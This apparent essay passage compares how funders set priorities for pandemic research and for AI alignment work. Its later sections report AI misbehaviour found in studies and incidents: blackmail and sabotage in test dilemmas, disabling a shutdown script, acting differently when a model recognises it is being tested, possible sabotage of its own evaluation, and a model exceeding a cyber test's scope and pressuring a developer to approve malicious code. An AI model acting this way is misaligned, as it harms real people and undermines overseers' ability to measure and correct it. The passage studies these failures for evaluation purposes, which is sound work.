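Glennerster and colleagues valued each life at $1.3 million, an estimate of what people worldwide would pay to reduce their risk of dying. They added lost economic output, using a relationship fitted to five past pandemics, and the future earnings students lose when schools close. The total came to $712 billion a year, 73% of it from deaths.

The $712 billion is a constant yearly amount with the same present value as a stream of losses that grows with incomes. At the assumed 4% discount rate and 1.6% income growth, the expected loss in the first year is about $427 billion. Anyone comparing $712 billion with this year's research budget is therefore using a figure that includes much larger losses from later years.

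The economists then valued building vaccine factories in advance as a way to reduce the loss. It took about two years from the detection of Covid-19 to produce enough vaccine for 70% of the world's people, and most of the delay came from expanding production after regulators had approved the vaccines. The advance factories would cost $60 billion to build and $5 billion a year to maintain. With them, the world could vaccinate 70% of people within six months in the next pandemic, about seven months sooner than if it waited to build the factories.

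If only the next pandemic at least half as severe as Covid-19 is counted, the program adds $539 billion in expected benefits and $35 billion in costs, after subtracting income from renting out the factories before that pandemic. The net gain is $504 billion, and the benefit-cost ratio (BCR) is about 15. The table shows, in billions of dollars, how the results change with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Expected yearly loss from pandemics | Net gain from building early |
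|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | 712 | 504 |
| Pandemics half as likely | 356 | 293 |
| Pandemics twice as likely | 1,165 | 749 |
| Cap on severity halved | 494 | 402 |
| Cap on severity removed | 1,486 | 1,255 |
| Discount rate of 2% | 2,136 | 1,045 |

Removing the cap leaves human extinction as the only limit and more than doubles the estimated loss. Over 70% of the expected deaths then come from pandemics deadlier than the highest estimate for the 1918 flu. Historical data on smaller epidemics cannot show whether the curve still holds at that scale.

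The decision to build depends much less on assumptions about extreme pandemics than the estimate of the loss does. Glennerster and colleagues found that pandemics would have to be 20 times less likely before waiting became the better choice. A funder deciding only whether to start the program can therefore ignore most of the argument about extremes, but it matters to a funder dividing money between pandemics and other problems, because that decision depends on the size of the loss.

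The study also allows a rough calculation of marginal returns, because the economists valued programs of three sizes.

| Up-front spending | Net gain | Extra net gain per extra up-front dollar |
|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | $303 billion | $10.10 |
| $60 billion | $504 billion | $6.70 |
| $113 billion | $705 billion | $3.80 |

Returns diminish as programs get larger, but the benefits from the last dollars spent on the largest program still far exceed their cost. The economists still based their main proposal on the middle program, because a much larger one might be more than governments could finance or might raise construction costs in ways the model leaves out.

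These gains depend on a known mechanism. In the model, there is an 80% chance that at least one type of vaccine will work against the next virus, and vaccines can prevent half of the harm that remains after other measures. If they could prevent only 3% of it, building early would no longer be worthwhile. HIV caused a global pandemic and still has no vaccine, so the risk that no vaccine will work is real.

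Glennerster and colleagues also argue that research on new antiviral drugs is likely to be a good investment because the expected losses are so large. This argument is weaker than their case for factories, because a large loss does not show that research can reduce it. They could estimate a factory's output from existing factories, but they had no comparable way to estimate what a search for a new drug would produce.

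### WHO's priority list and Disease X

WHO started its R&D Blueprint, a plan to speed up research on epidemic diseases, in 2015 after outbreaks of Ebola and MERS, a coronavirus disease. WHO wanted to direct research toward diseases that could cause an international emergency and had few or no vaccines or treatments. The plan doesn't put a price on future outbreaks.

*World Health Organization Methodology to Prioritize Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Si Mehand, Millett and colleagues, 2018) describes how 24 experts revised the WHO's list of priority diseases in January 2017. The experts started with 18 diseases and narrowed them to 13. Each expert then compared the 13 on weighted criteria, such as how easily a disease spreads between people and how much it could disrupt society. Software combined the comparisons into one score per disease. Six diseases scored clearly higher than the rest, including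 Ebola and two coronavirus diseases, MERS and SARS. The other scores were too close to separate, so the experts chose among those diseases in a further round of scoring and discussion.

The ranking hardly changed when WHO staff altered the weights or fed the same data into a different tool. As with CHNRI rankings, these checks could not detect a mistake that most of the experts shared. Si Mehand and colleagues acknowledge that the diseases with the most support had all caused major outbreaks recently, a likely source of such mistakes. The list therefore still depended on past events, but on the ones the experts remembered best rather than on a long record.

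The 2018 list also had an entry for "Disease X," a serious epidemic caused by a pathogen not yet known to infect people. Nobody can develop a vaccine for an unknown pathogen, so the entry mainly supports research that could help against many pathogens. *Developing vaccines against epidemic-prone emerging infectious diseases* describes how the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) funded research on vaccines against particular diseases and, separately, on technologies that could quickly produce a vaccine against a new one.

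French health authorities had Disease X, a placeholder for a disease not yet known, scored alongside known diseases. In *Prioritisation of infectious diseases from a public health perspective*, 98 physicians rated 95 diseases or groups of diseases on ten criteria, including how common each was and what share of patients it killed. Disease X finished among the top 15. But an unknown disease has no known death rate, so its score must reflect whatever disease each physician imagined. The result shows that the physicians took the possibility seriously, but it is little help in deciding how much money to spend on it.

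### What the list did for coronavirus research

Covid-19 provides a partial test of the Blueprint, because both SARS and MERS were on the 2017 and 2018 lists. Kagan, Moran-Gilad and Fire (2020), in *Scientometric trends for coronaviruses and other emerging viral infections*, examined about two decades of research papers. SARS and MERS accounted for 0.4% of virology papers, compared with 7.9% for HIV. Research on SARS surged after the 2002–2004 outbreak and fell sharply after 2005. Neither disease's share of research grew after WHO made it a priority.

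Funding was similarly small before the 2018 list. *The allocation of US$105 billion in global funding from G20 countries* found that coronaviruses received $0.5 billion of the $105 billion that public and charitable funders spent on infectious disease research between 2000 and 2017. By early August 2020, the same researchers had tracked $1.6 billion for Covid-19 research, more than three times the coronavirus total for those 18 years.

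The evidence is too limited to show that the list had no effect. The data on papers ended in March 2019, about a year after the 2018 list, and a new grant often takes longer than that to produce a paper. Research on SARS and MERS might also have declined further without the list. CEPI funded MERS vaccines, but it also funded vaccines for chikungunya, which was not on the list, so it was not simply following WHO. At most, the figures show that two or three years of priority status did not produce a visible shift toward coronaviruses before the pandemic.

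Funders could have reached the same priority by reasoning from biology. The physician Amesh Adalja recalls in *Amesh Adalja* (2020), an interview, that a 2018 report he led recommended better surveillance of respiratory RNA viruses, a class that includes the virus that causes Covid-19. The class is broad, so one success is weak evidence that such reasoning can identify the next pandemic. But the recommendation was specific enough to guide surveillance, and it didn't require the pathogen to have already caused an outbreak.

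### Planning by viral family

WHO adopted a similar approach when it next revised the list. According to its *Pathogens prioritization* (2024), more than 200 scientists considered 1,652 pathogens, grouped into 28 families of viruses and one group of bacteria. Each family had its own panel, which first removed pathogens with little potential to cause an epidemic. Panel members answered questions independently, saw the group's anonymous answers, and could then change their own. They rated each remaining pathogen's risk from 1 to 5, or said there were too few data to judge. A larger committee reviewed the panels' recommendations in May 2024.

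The scientists also chose "prototype" pathogens, each representing others in its family. Researchers who learn how to make a vaccine against the prototype may be able to adapt it quickly for a relative. "Pathogen X", the unknown threat, can now be a known pathogen that is not dangerous enough to cause an international emergency today but could become so through plausible biological changes.

WHO compares the old habit of studying familiar pathogens to looking for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. Its report instead recommends some research on every pathogen family, including those that seem to pose little risk. This spreads the budget more widely than the experts' ratings alone would justify, which is sensible if the ratings are unreliable for the families scientists have studied least.

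Research on one virus can help with vaccines for a related virus, but the first virus's death toll can be a poor guide to the second's. SARS and Covid-19 are caused by closely related viruses, so a laboratory that had kept working on SARS would have been well placed to help with Covid-19. SARS killed about 1,000 people at most, while Covid-19 killed millions because it was much harder to contain. A forecast of Covid-19 deaths based on SARS would therefore have been too low by a factor of thousands.

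Funders could still pay for general preparations against a pathogen from an unfamiliar family, such as surveillance, clinical trial networks and adaptable vaccine technologies, but they would have no close relative of the pathogen on which to test them. Funders also can't use the experts' ratings to decide how much to spend on these preparations, because the ratings, like CHNRI scores, don't measure marginal returns.

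## How is alignment money allocated now?

Philanthropic funders gave roughly $570 million to AI safety in 2025 and expect to give about $1.9 billion in 2026. These totals are sums of the figures in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a list of funders current as of November 1. AI safety includes policy work, computer security and training programs as well as alignment. The table gives the amounts in millions of dollars.

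| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff working on AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | 75 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | 3 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | 18 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | 11 |
| Astralis Foundation | – | 100 | 12 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | 35 | 64 | 10 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | 2 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | 1 |
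| Five smaller funders | 17 | 53 | 8 |

Many of these figures are best guesses, and some money appears in two rows because funders give to each other. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is Manifund's estimate. In June the foundation said it was finalizing more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience," which includes defenses against biological and cyber attacks as well as the safety of AI models. By November it had not published a list of those grants.

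Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, supplied about 72% of the 2025 total and expects to supply more than half in 2026. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) uses a slightly narrower count, covering technical safety, security and building the field. By that count, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and $352 million in August 2026 alone.

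Governments have also become large funders. A dataset of events in the field's history up to June 2026 lists about $159 million from the UK's AI Security Institute and the taskforce that preceded it, $74 million from the British research agency ARIA, $36.5 million from Canada, and about $20 million each from Australia and the US National Science Foundation. Several of these are multi-year budgets, so they can't be added directly to the yearly totals above. Neither set of figures includes what AI companies spend on their own alignment research.

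Much more money may be coming. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed its shares in November 2026. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the company was valued at roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading. If shareholders gave 0.1% of that to AI safety, their donations would nearly match what all the funders in the table expect to give this year. Coefficient Giving was already planning for a wave of new donations in September, although it could not tell how large it would be or when it would come.

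### Staff judgment at Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving finds grants in three ways, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a post recruiting new staff. It considers proposals, many of them sent in response to a public call. It renews past grants, focusing especially on expanding the organizations that have done best. It looks for gaps in the field, then recruits founders and helps them set up organizations to fill those gaps. Its staff have shifted toward creating organizations as they have come to expect powerful AI sooner, and they closed one call for proposals to make time for this work.

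They have also made decisions faster. A typical grant now needs approval from one person besides the staff member who investigated it. Twelve days after its first conversation with the founder, Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for an institute that will encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety. Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving.

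Staff compare each grant's expected return with a minimum applied "on the current margin." This minimum plays the same role as λ in the equal-margins rule, so a project can be worth its cost and still fall below the minimum. Neither post gives a figure for it.

A reader who has evaluated grants for SFF objected to the recruiting post. The reader named five organizations that could each use another $10 million well, and asked why money was going unspent if such opportunities were so easy to find. Coefficient Giving replied that some of these organizations wanted other donors to preserve their own independence, some could use more money but not well enough to meet its minimum standard, and some were waiting for staff to look at them again.

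The last reason suggests that staff time is scarcer than money. Suppose a grantmaker has time for one more investigation this year, and any money left over will produce $2 of benefit per dollar next year. It could investigate a $1 million grant that would produce $5 of benefit per dollar, or a $20 million grant that would produce $3. It should investigate the larger grant, which would produce $20 million more benefit than leaving the money unspent, compared with $3 million more for the smaller grant.

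This is probably part of why Coefficient Giving made most of its grants above $20 million for global catastrophic risks in 2026. It also puts small, unfamiliar alignment agendas at a disadvantage, because they take at least as much time to investigate as large ones. The recruiting post estimates that a new grantmaker would move more than $30 million in the first year, so hiring may increase the total benefit more than choosing more carefully among the grants that existing staff can investigate.

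### How the S-process turns judgments into grants

SFF was set up to distribute the money of the investor Jaan Tallinn. It uses software that applies the equal-margins rule to evaluators' opinions. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) calls the procedure the S-process, short for "simulation process." It works as follows:

1. Organizations apply, and the funder chooses a group of evaluators, called recommenders. There were twelve in 2025.
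2. For each application, a recommender enters the value of the first dollar, the amount of funding beyond which another dollar would be worth nothing, and the shape of the curve between those points.
3. The recommenders read each other's judgments, discuss their disagreements and revise their curves.
4. The funder draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how valuable it would be to let each one direct a first dollar and how fast that value falls.
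5. The software hands out the budget $1,000 at a time. Each $1,000 goes to the recommender with the highest remaining value on the funder's curves, and then to the application with the highest remaining value on that recommender's curves. The software lowers both values and repeats the step until the money runs out.
6. The funder can adjust the results before making the grants.

According to a recommender's account in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), the core process has stayed the same since 2021, except for an added preliminary round of evaluation.

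Suppose a single recommender has $1.6 million to distribute and draws every curve as a straight line.

| Applicant | Value of the first dollar | Funding at which another dollar is worth nothing | Grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | $1 million | $0.6 million |
| B | 8 | $2 million | $1 million |
| C | 3 | $0.5 million | $0 |

The first $200,000 goes to A, which lowers the value of its next dollar from 10 to 8. The money then alternates between A and B until the budget runs out, when another dollar would be worth 4 to either. C gets nothing because its first dollar would be worth only 3.

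The values have no natural unit. If a recommender multiplied all of them by ten, the grants would stay the same, so nobody has to estimate lives saved or disasters prevented. This makes the S-process practical for alignment, where such estimates are hardest. Unlike CHNRI scores, the curves also describe how quickly the value of additional funding falls as an application receives more. But they are still opinions, and nobody can yet check them against the harm the research prevented.

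Applicants also have a reason to exaggerate how much money they can use. Suppose an applicant's first dollar is worth 8, and the value of each further dollar falls in a straight line to zero at the most the applicant can use. If the budget runs out when the next dollar is worth 4, an applicant that can use up to $200,000 receives $100,000. If it persuades the recommender that it could use $400,000, its grant doubles, although its best work is no better. Recommenders can bend the line to correct for this, but one recommender in the 2021 round thought they had corrected far too little.

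### One enthusiast or broad support

An application needs only one enthusiastic recommender with money to direct. In 2025 the recommenders were split into three tracks, called Main, Freedom and Fairness. The Freedom Track's three recommenders directed $1,561,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, while the Main Track's six directed $46,000. If the fund had required a majority, the institute might have received very little.

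SFF also uses a simulated recommender whose curves are the average of the other recommenders' curves. This helps applications that many recommenders like moderately, and it accounted for $676,000 of the $919,000 recommended for FAR AI, an alignment research organization.

Funding a project because an evaluator is enthusiastic about it makes sense if a few unusual projects will produce most of the benefit. But when a dozen people estimate the same project's value, the highest estimate is likely to be too high even if their average is right, so a funder should shrink extreme estimates before acting on them.

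### Where the next dollars would go

Because SFF has a full set of curves, it can calculate how it would allocate a larger budget. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) reports the results for an extra $5 million and an extra $15 million. The table shows the amounts for five recipients, in thousands of dollars.

| Recipient | Recommended in the 2025 round | Extra if the budget grew by $5 million | Extra if it grew by $15 million |
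|---|---|---|---|
| Palisade Research | 1,133 | 40 | 460 |
| FAR AI | 919 | 250 | 610 |
| METR, which evaluates AI models | 548 | 220 | 1,210 |
| MATS, which trains alignment researchers | 289 | 90 | 220 |
| Timaeus, which studies how models learn | 276 | 100 | 450 |

Palisade had the largest grant of the five but would have received the least from the next $5 million. A donor who copied the original grants would therefore have given Palisade too much, in the recommenders' judgment. The last column is less reliable because the funder's curves for the recommenders covered only the first $5 million. SFF divided the remaining $10 million among the recommenders in proportion to the existing curves.

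These are effectively estimates of marginal returns, but in different units. Another donor can use them to fill the gaps without repeating the evaluation, which could be especially useful to people with new money and no staff.

### The 2026 round

In its main round for 2026, SFF recommended $63.13 million for 115 grants, more than twice the upper end of its estimate. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

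| Recommended by | 2025 estimate | 2025 result | 2026 estimate | 2026 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | 6–12 | 14.97 | 10–20 | 13.49 |
| Freedom Track | 2–4 | 13.99 | 2–4 | 31.22 |
| Fairness Track | 2–4 | 1.80 | 2–4 | 8.02 |
| Simulated average recommender | – | 3.58 | – | 10.40 |
| Total | 10–20 | 34.33 | 14–28 | 63.13 |

The estimates were not limits. The funders' curves determine how much money passes through each recommender, so the result depends heavily on which recommenders the funders trust. A track's name is a poor guide to what it funds. In 2025, the Freedom Track recommended $13.99 million, but applications aimed only at freedom received $1.11 million from all the tracks together. Most of SFF's 2025 money, about $29 million, went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025).

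Nearly all the growth in 2026 came from a second funder, Moskovitz, who provided $29.03 million. Tallinn provided $34.10 million, about the same as the year before. Since Moskovitz is also a main source of Coefficient Giving's money, some of his contribution might have reached the same organizations anyway. SFF's counterfactual share could therefore be well below 100% even for its best grants.

The head of the company that runs the larger round said that the process had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators, and that the company had not facilitated some of the grants they recommended. The people responsible for the grants may therefore still reject the division of money that a formula calculates from the evaluators' curves. SFF has since set up an advisory panel of outside organizations to advise on disputed proposals.

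Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka announced in July 2026, adapts the S-process for any number of funders. Funders can join or leave at any time without committing money in advance, according to the launch post, *Lightcone Commons* (2026). Selected people can also make immediate grants, which the next round pays back. The organizers expected the first round to distribute about $45 million and hope to run a round every month. They had published no results by November 1.

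Tallinn and Moskovitz are among its funders too, and at least two of its fifteen evaluators also served as SFF recommenders in 2025. If both groups reject a project, the two rejections are therefore not fully independent.

### Counting research-years

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published models that compared training and outreach programs by how much research they would produce. It measured research in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is a year of work by a machine learning scientist of average ability, done now, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness. Adversarial robustness research aims to make AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them.

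The analysts counted a PhD student's year of work as 0.1 times a scientist's and a professor's as 10 times a scientist's. They treated research on trojans, which are harmful behaviors hidden in a model until something triggers them, as ten times as relevant as research on adversarial robustness. They reduced the value of research by 20% for each year of delay. They calculated a program's benefit as the QARYs its participants would produce with it, minus those they would produce without it.

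The Center's simplest example is an imaginary $200,000 program for ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and then working on adversarial robustness for 58 years. Without the program, they would all work on topics that do nothing for safety. Ignoring delay, each student adds 0.02 × 58, or 1.16 QARYs. The program therefore adds 11.6 QARYs, or 58 QARYs per $1 million. The next table gives the results for real programs, after all the adjustments.

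| Program | Cost | QARYs added | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship for high school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| University student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Workshop at NeurIPS, a major AI conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

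The social event supposedly produced QARYs for about $35 each. Even if that figure were right, it would be the average return for one small event. A second event at the same conference would reach many of the same people, so a funder could not expect to buy another 29,000 QARYs with $1 million. The Center warned that the ranking might change at other budgets.

The estimates also depend on a few contested inputs. Those for the four student programs fell by factors of roughly 20 to 70 once they allowed for delay, changes in productivity and people leaving the field, but their order stayed the same. The discount rate matters more when comparing students with professionals, who can start sooner. At the Center's rate, a research-year today is worth as much as six research-years eight years from now. Someone might instead think research becomes 20% more valuable each year, because future researchers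 will have more advanced AI to study. They would value a research-year today at less than a quarter of one eight years from now.

Relevance matters most. The Center acknowledged that switching between two plausible views of which research is relevant could change a program's estimated benefit a thousandfold. This limits the use of QARYs for dividing money among alignment agendas. To compare interpretability with AI control, an analyst must first enter how much a year of research on each is worth, which is what the funder wants to find out.

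One reader asked which of the model's inputs came from evidence and which from the Center's own views, and how the Center had estimated differences in ability. Others could not see how paying one scientist for one year could produce 84 QARYs. The figure came from assuming that the scientist was ten times as able as average and worked on a topic ten times as relevant, then applying a discount. The Center said it had given most of the assumptions only brief thought, and that QARYs did not count the work of politicians or lobbyists.

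The models still gave critics specific numbers to dispute, which an unexplained grant decision does not. The Center said the models had helped it evaluate programs, and it invited people who disagreed to publish their own models.

### A model built around timelines

The Global Priorities Project had earlier proposed a model closer to what a funder choosing among agendas needs. According to the proposal's abstract, hosted by the Future of Life Institute, the project planned to estimate "the marginal cost-effectiveness of extra resources in AI safety." The model would allow for diminishing returns and for uncertainty about when human-level AI will arrive, what kind of system it will be, and whether a better system will quickly replace it. Its inputs would come from published forecasts, expert opinion and a study of how well people had predicted the right responses to past challenges.

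The proposal mainly argues that the best work depends on how soon human-level AI arrives. Direct safety work should come first if it is near, while theory and field-building become more valuable if it is distant. The table uses invented returns to show how such a model might compare the next dollar spent in two areas.

| | Return if AI arrives soon | Return if AI arrives late | Expected return at a 40% chance of soon | Expected return at a 60% chance of soon |
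|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct safety work | 5 | 1 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| Theory | 0.5 | 4 | 2.6 | 1.9 |

At a 40% chance the funder should be indifferent between direct work and theory, and at 60% the next dollar should clearly go to direct work. The return on direct work will fall as it receives more money, so theory may still deserve some of the budget. Coefficient Giving hedges similarly but doesn't publish a formula. One of its teams plans for transformative AI to arrive within a few years, while the others divide the work by subject and plan for a range of dates.

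The choice depends only partly on forecasts of when AI will arrive. It also depends on the four returns in the table, and for now those estimates would come mostly from expert judgment.

### How good is expert judgment?

In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, asked experts to score areas of AI safety research on importance and tractability. These criteria resemble Ruttan's two questions about agricultural research, so a funder should multiply the scores and then ask whether someone else would pay for the work anyway.

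In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested agreement on pairs of safety research proposals. They estimated that human judges would match the experts' labels on 77% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The best AI model they tested matched 60%, so AI is not yet an easy solution to the shortage of grantmakers.

If the labels are correct, and judges are equally accurate on close and lopsided pairs, judges who pick the better proposal 77% of the time achieve about 54% of the improvement over guessing that perfect judges would. Judges probably do better when one proposal is far superior, which would raise that share. But the labels are opinions about research whose effect on future AI systems nobody has observed. Judges in the test also only have to pick the better proposal, whereas an S-process recommender has to judge how much better it is at every level of funding.

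### Does money follow research attention?

The dataset that lists the government programs also compares grants with the number of research papers in each area. It has 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, and its compiler found that money and attention rarely rise together. Interpretability received roughly $1 million in recorded grants and had about 37 times as many papers as expected for that amount, based on the field's average number of papers per grant dollar. Governance, scalable oversight and agent foundations (a branch of alignment theory) received more money than expected for their number of papers.

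The dataset is too incomplete to support a change in funding. The $764 million in the comparison comes from 79 entries, whereas Coefficient Giving's public lists show 232 grants for 2025 alone. The dataset counts the entire budgets of several government institutes as spending on evaluations, which test AI models for dangerous abilities. Its keyword searches for papers also miss some relevant work and pick up unrelated papers.

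Counting one more investment could reverse the result for interpretability. Investors put $50 million into Goodfire, an interpretability company, but the dataset keeps investments separate from grants. With that money included, interpretability would have slightly fewer papers than expected for its funding. Including spending inside AI companies, which employ many of the field's leading researchers, would widen the difference.

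Even with complete data, a funder would not know whether an area needs more money. An area with many papers and few grants might have capable researchers who can't get funding, or companies might already be paying for the work.

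## What could alignment funders measure in place of crop yields or disease burden?

Ideally, an alignment funder would measure how much each agenda lowers the chance that AI systems cause a catastrophe. Nobody can observe that chance, so funders need a proxy, something they can measure in its place. The table lists five candidate proxies and their nearest counterparts in agriculture and health.

| Candidate | Nearest counterpart |
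|---|---|
| How often a model misbehaves in tests | Yields on experimental plots |
| Recorded incidents | Disease burden, or crop losses in past epidemics |
| Adoption of a technique by AI developers | Share of farmland planted with a new variety |
| Papers and citations | Patents that cite a grant's papers |
| Experts' forecasts of catastrophe | Expected yearly loss from future pandemics |

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) suggests checking a proxy by asking whether researchers who succeeded on it would believe they had come closer to their real goal. A funder dividing a budget between agendas needs a stricter standard, in which the proxy rises in step with the real benefit and at the same rate in every agenda. Otherwise, money will go to whichever agenda has the easiest measure.

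### Misbehavior in tests

Developers often test for misbehavior with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmarks are quick and repeatable, like trials on experimental plots. Economists can scale plot yields down to match working farms, but nobody knows how to adjust benchmark scores to match how AI models behave in actual use.

AI agents can now improve benchmark scores with little human help. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to each of ten failures, including deception, leaking private information and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). Working in parallel, the agents proposed training methods and tried each one on a small model for about 30 minutes. The score, based on three to five benchmarks, was the share of the gap between the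 original model's performance and perfect performance that the training closed. The best methods closed between 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a goal is measured).

These gains carried over to other tests. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The chosen methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and nearly always reduced misbehavior in longer automated conversations designed to provoke it. Using several benchmarks seems to have been essential, because agents that worked on only one did not find a method that carried over. The scores themselves are somewhat too high, because each is the best of roughly 150 noisy results.

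Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Claude Why* that a score can also improve while a problem goes unnoticed. They gave an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, fictional dilemmas that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They then trained copies of the model on different texts, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words).

| Training data | Tokens | Misbehavior in the test |
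|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI resists temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also explains its values | About 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

The last two methods look equally effective on this test, but the model trained on advice did best overall in a separate automated assessment of many kinds of misbehavior. A funder who looked only at the test would miss that difference. Training on dilemmas like those in the test had lowered the test score without reducing misbehavior in separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it leaves most of the misalignment in place while making it harder to detect.

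The success of the advice data may not be typical. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly," and that Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

The more optimistic results from Chen and colleagues are compatible with this, because generalizing from one deception benchmark to another is easier than generalizing from blackmail to misbehavior in general. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether their gains last through extensive reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on other tasks. Kutasov and colleagues found that theirs did. A funder comparing two methods should therefore ask for results in situations unlike the training data, and after any later training.

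Tests can also exaggerate misalignment. Nanda and colleagues investigated a case in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script to finish a set of math problems. The model's written reasoning suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When the researchers told it that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied. A funder who had counted the original behavior as resistance to human control would have spent money on a problem caused by a badly worded prompt.

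### When a model recognizes the test

Unlike wheat, an AI model may behave differently if it suspects it is being tested, a suspicion researchers call evaluation awareness. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Let a be the share of test runs in which a model thinks it is being tested. Let m₁ be its rate of misbehavior in those runs, and m₂ its rate in the others. The measured rate is:

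a · m₁ + (1 − a) · m₂

Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the situations it treats as real and in none of those it treats as tests. If it recognizes half of the tests, the measured rate is 2.5%. If it recognizes 96% of them, the measured rate is 0.2%. A funder comparing the two figures would see measured misbehavior fall by 92%, even though the model's behavior in real use had not changed.

Evaluation awareness also makes a perfect score weaker evidence of good behavior. If a model never misbehaves in 1,000 runs, that normally rules out a true misbehavior rate above about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. If only the 40 runs in which the model didn't suspect a test are informative, they rule out only rates above about 7%.

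These examples use worst-case assumptions, because a model can consider that it might be in a test without concluding that it is, or without acting differently. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), discusses a stricter measure from Anthropic's own audits, which counts only transcripts in which awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice. The share was 43% for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. To correct the score, a funder needs to know whether those choices made the model's behavior look better or worse, and by how much, but cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no indication of either.

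Researchers have at least once partly corrected a misalignment score for a model's ability to recognize tests. Nanda and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests, largely because it had become better at recognizing them. When Lindsey's team subtracted a pattern of internal activity linked to that recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. The true rate could be higher, since the correction was incomplete, or lower, if altering the model's internals caused some of the misbehavior.

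Such corrections may become harder to check. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If a later model mentions tests less often, it might have stopped suspecting that it is being tested, or it might have stopped writing its suspicions down. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, adds that developers have used models to help debug the systems that test them, which would give a misaligned model a chance to sabotage its own evaluation.

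### Recorded incidents

Incidents are the closest equivalent to disease burden because they involve actual harm or a real risk of it. One occurred in July 2026, while the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing Claude Mythos 5's hacking skills. AISI asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access enabled and the model's usual cyber safeguards turned off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the model pressured a real developer to approve malicious code.

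Nine out of 43 doesn't estimate how often the model would do this in ordinary use, where its safeguards would be on. AISI also no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests, so it should record fewer such incidents even if models don't improve.

To measure progress by incidents, a funder would also have to know how much people use AI. Suppose companies report 10 incidents in a million agent tasks one year, and 50 in 20 million tasks the next. Incidents rose fivefold, but the rate per task fell by 75%. If companies also became more willing to report incidents, the true improvement would be larger. Epidemiologists can correct for similar problems with population figures and death certificates, but AI developers have no common system for reporting incidents or use.

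The cause of an incident can be disputed even when the incident is well documented. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the July test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. Suspicion of a test may have made the model behave worse, so m₁ can be higher than m₂. But Mythos 5 also attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when a model appears to think nothing is real.

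XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they were more aware of being tested. If training caused the improvement, funders should perhaps put additional money into more of it, but if the models recognized the test, that money might do more good in designing better tests.

Incidents also share the weakness of other rare-event records: small events may be a poor guide to the worst possible ones.

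### Adoption, papers and citations

A farmer who plants a new crop variety usually expects to profit from it, so wide adoption is good evidence that the variety works. An AI developer's adoption of a safeguard is weaker evidence, because the developer would receive only a small part of the benefit from preventing a catastrophe. It may therefore reject an effective safeguard that costs too much, or adopt a weak one because it is cheap.

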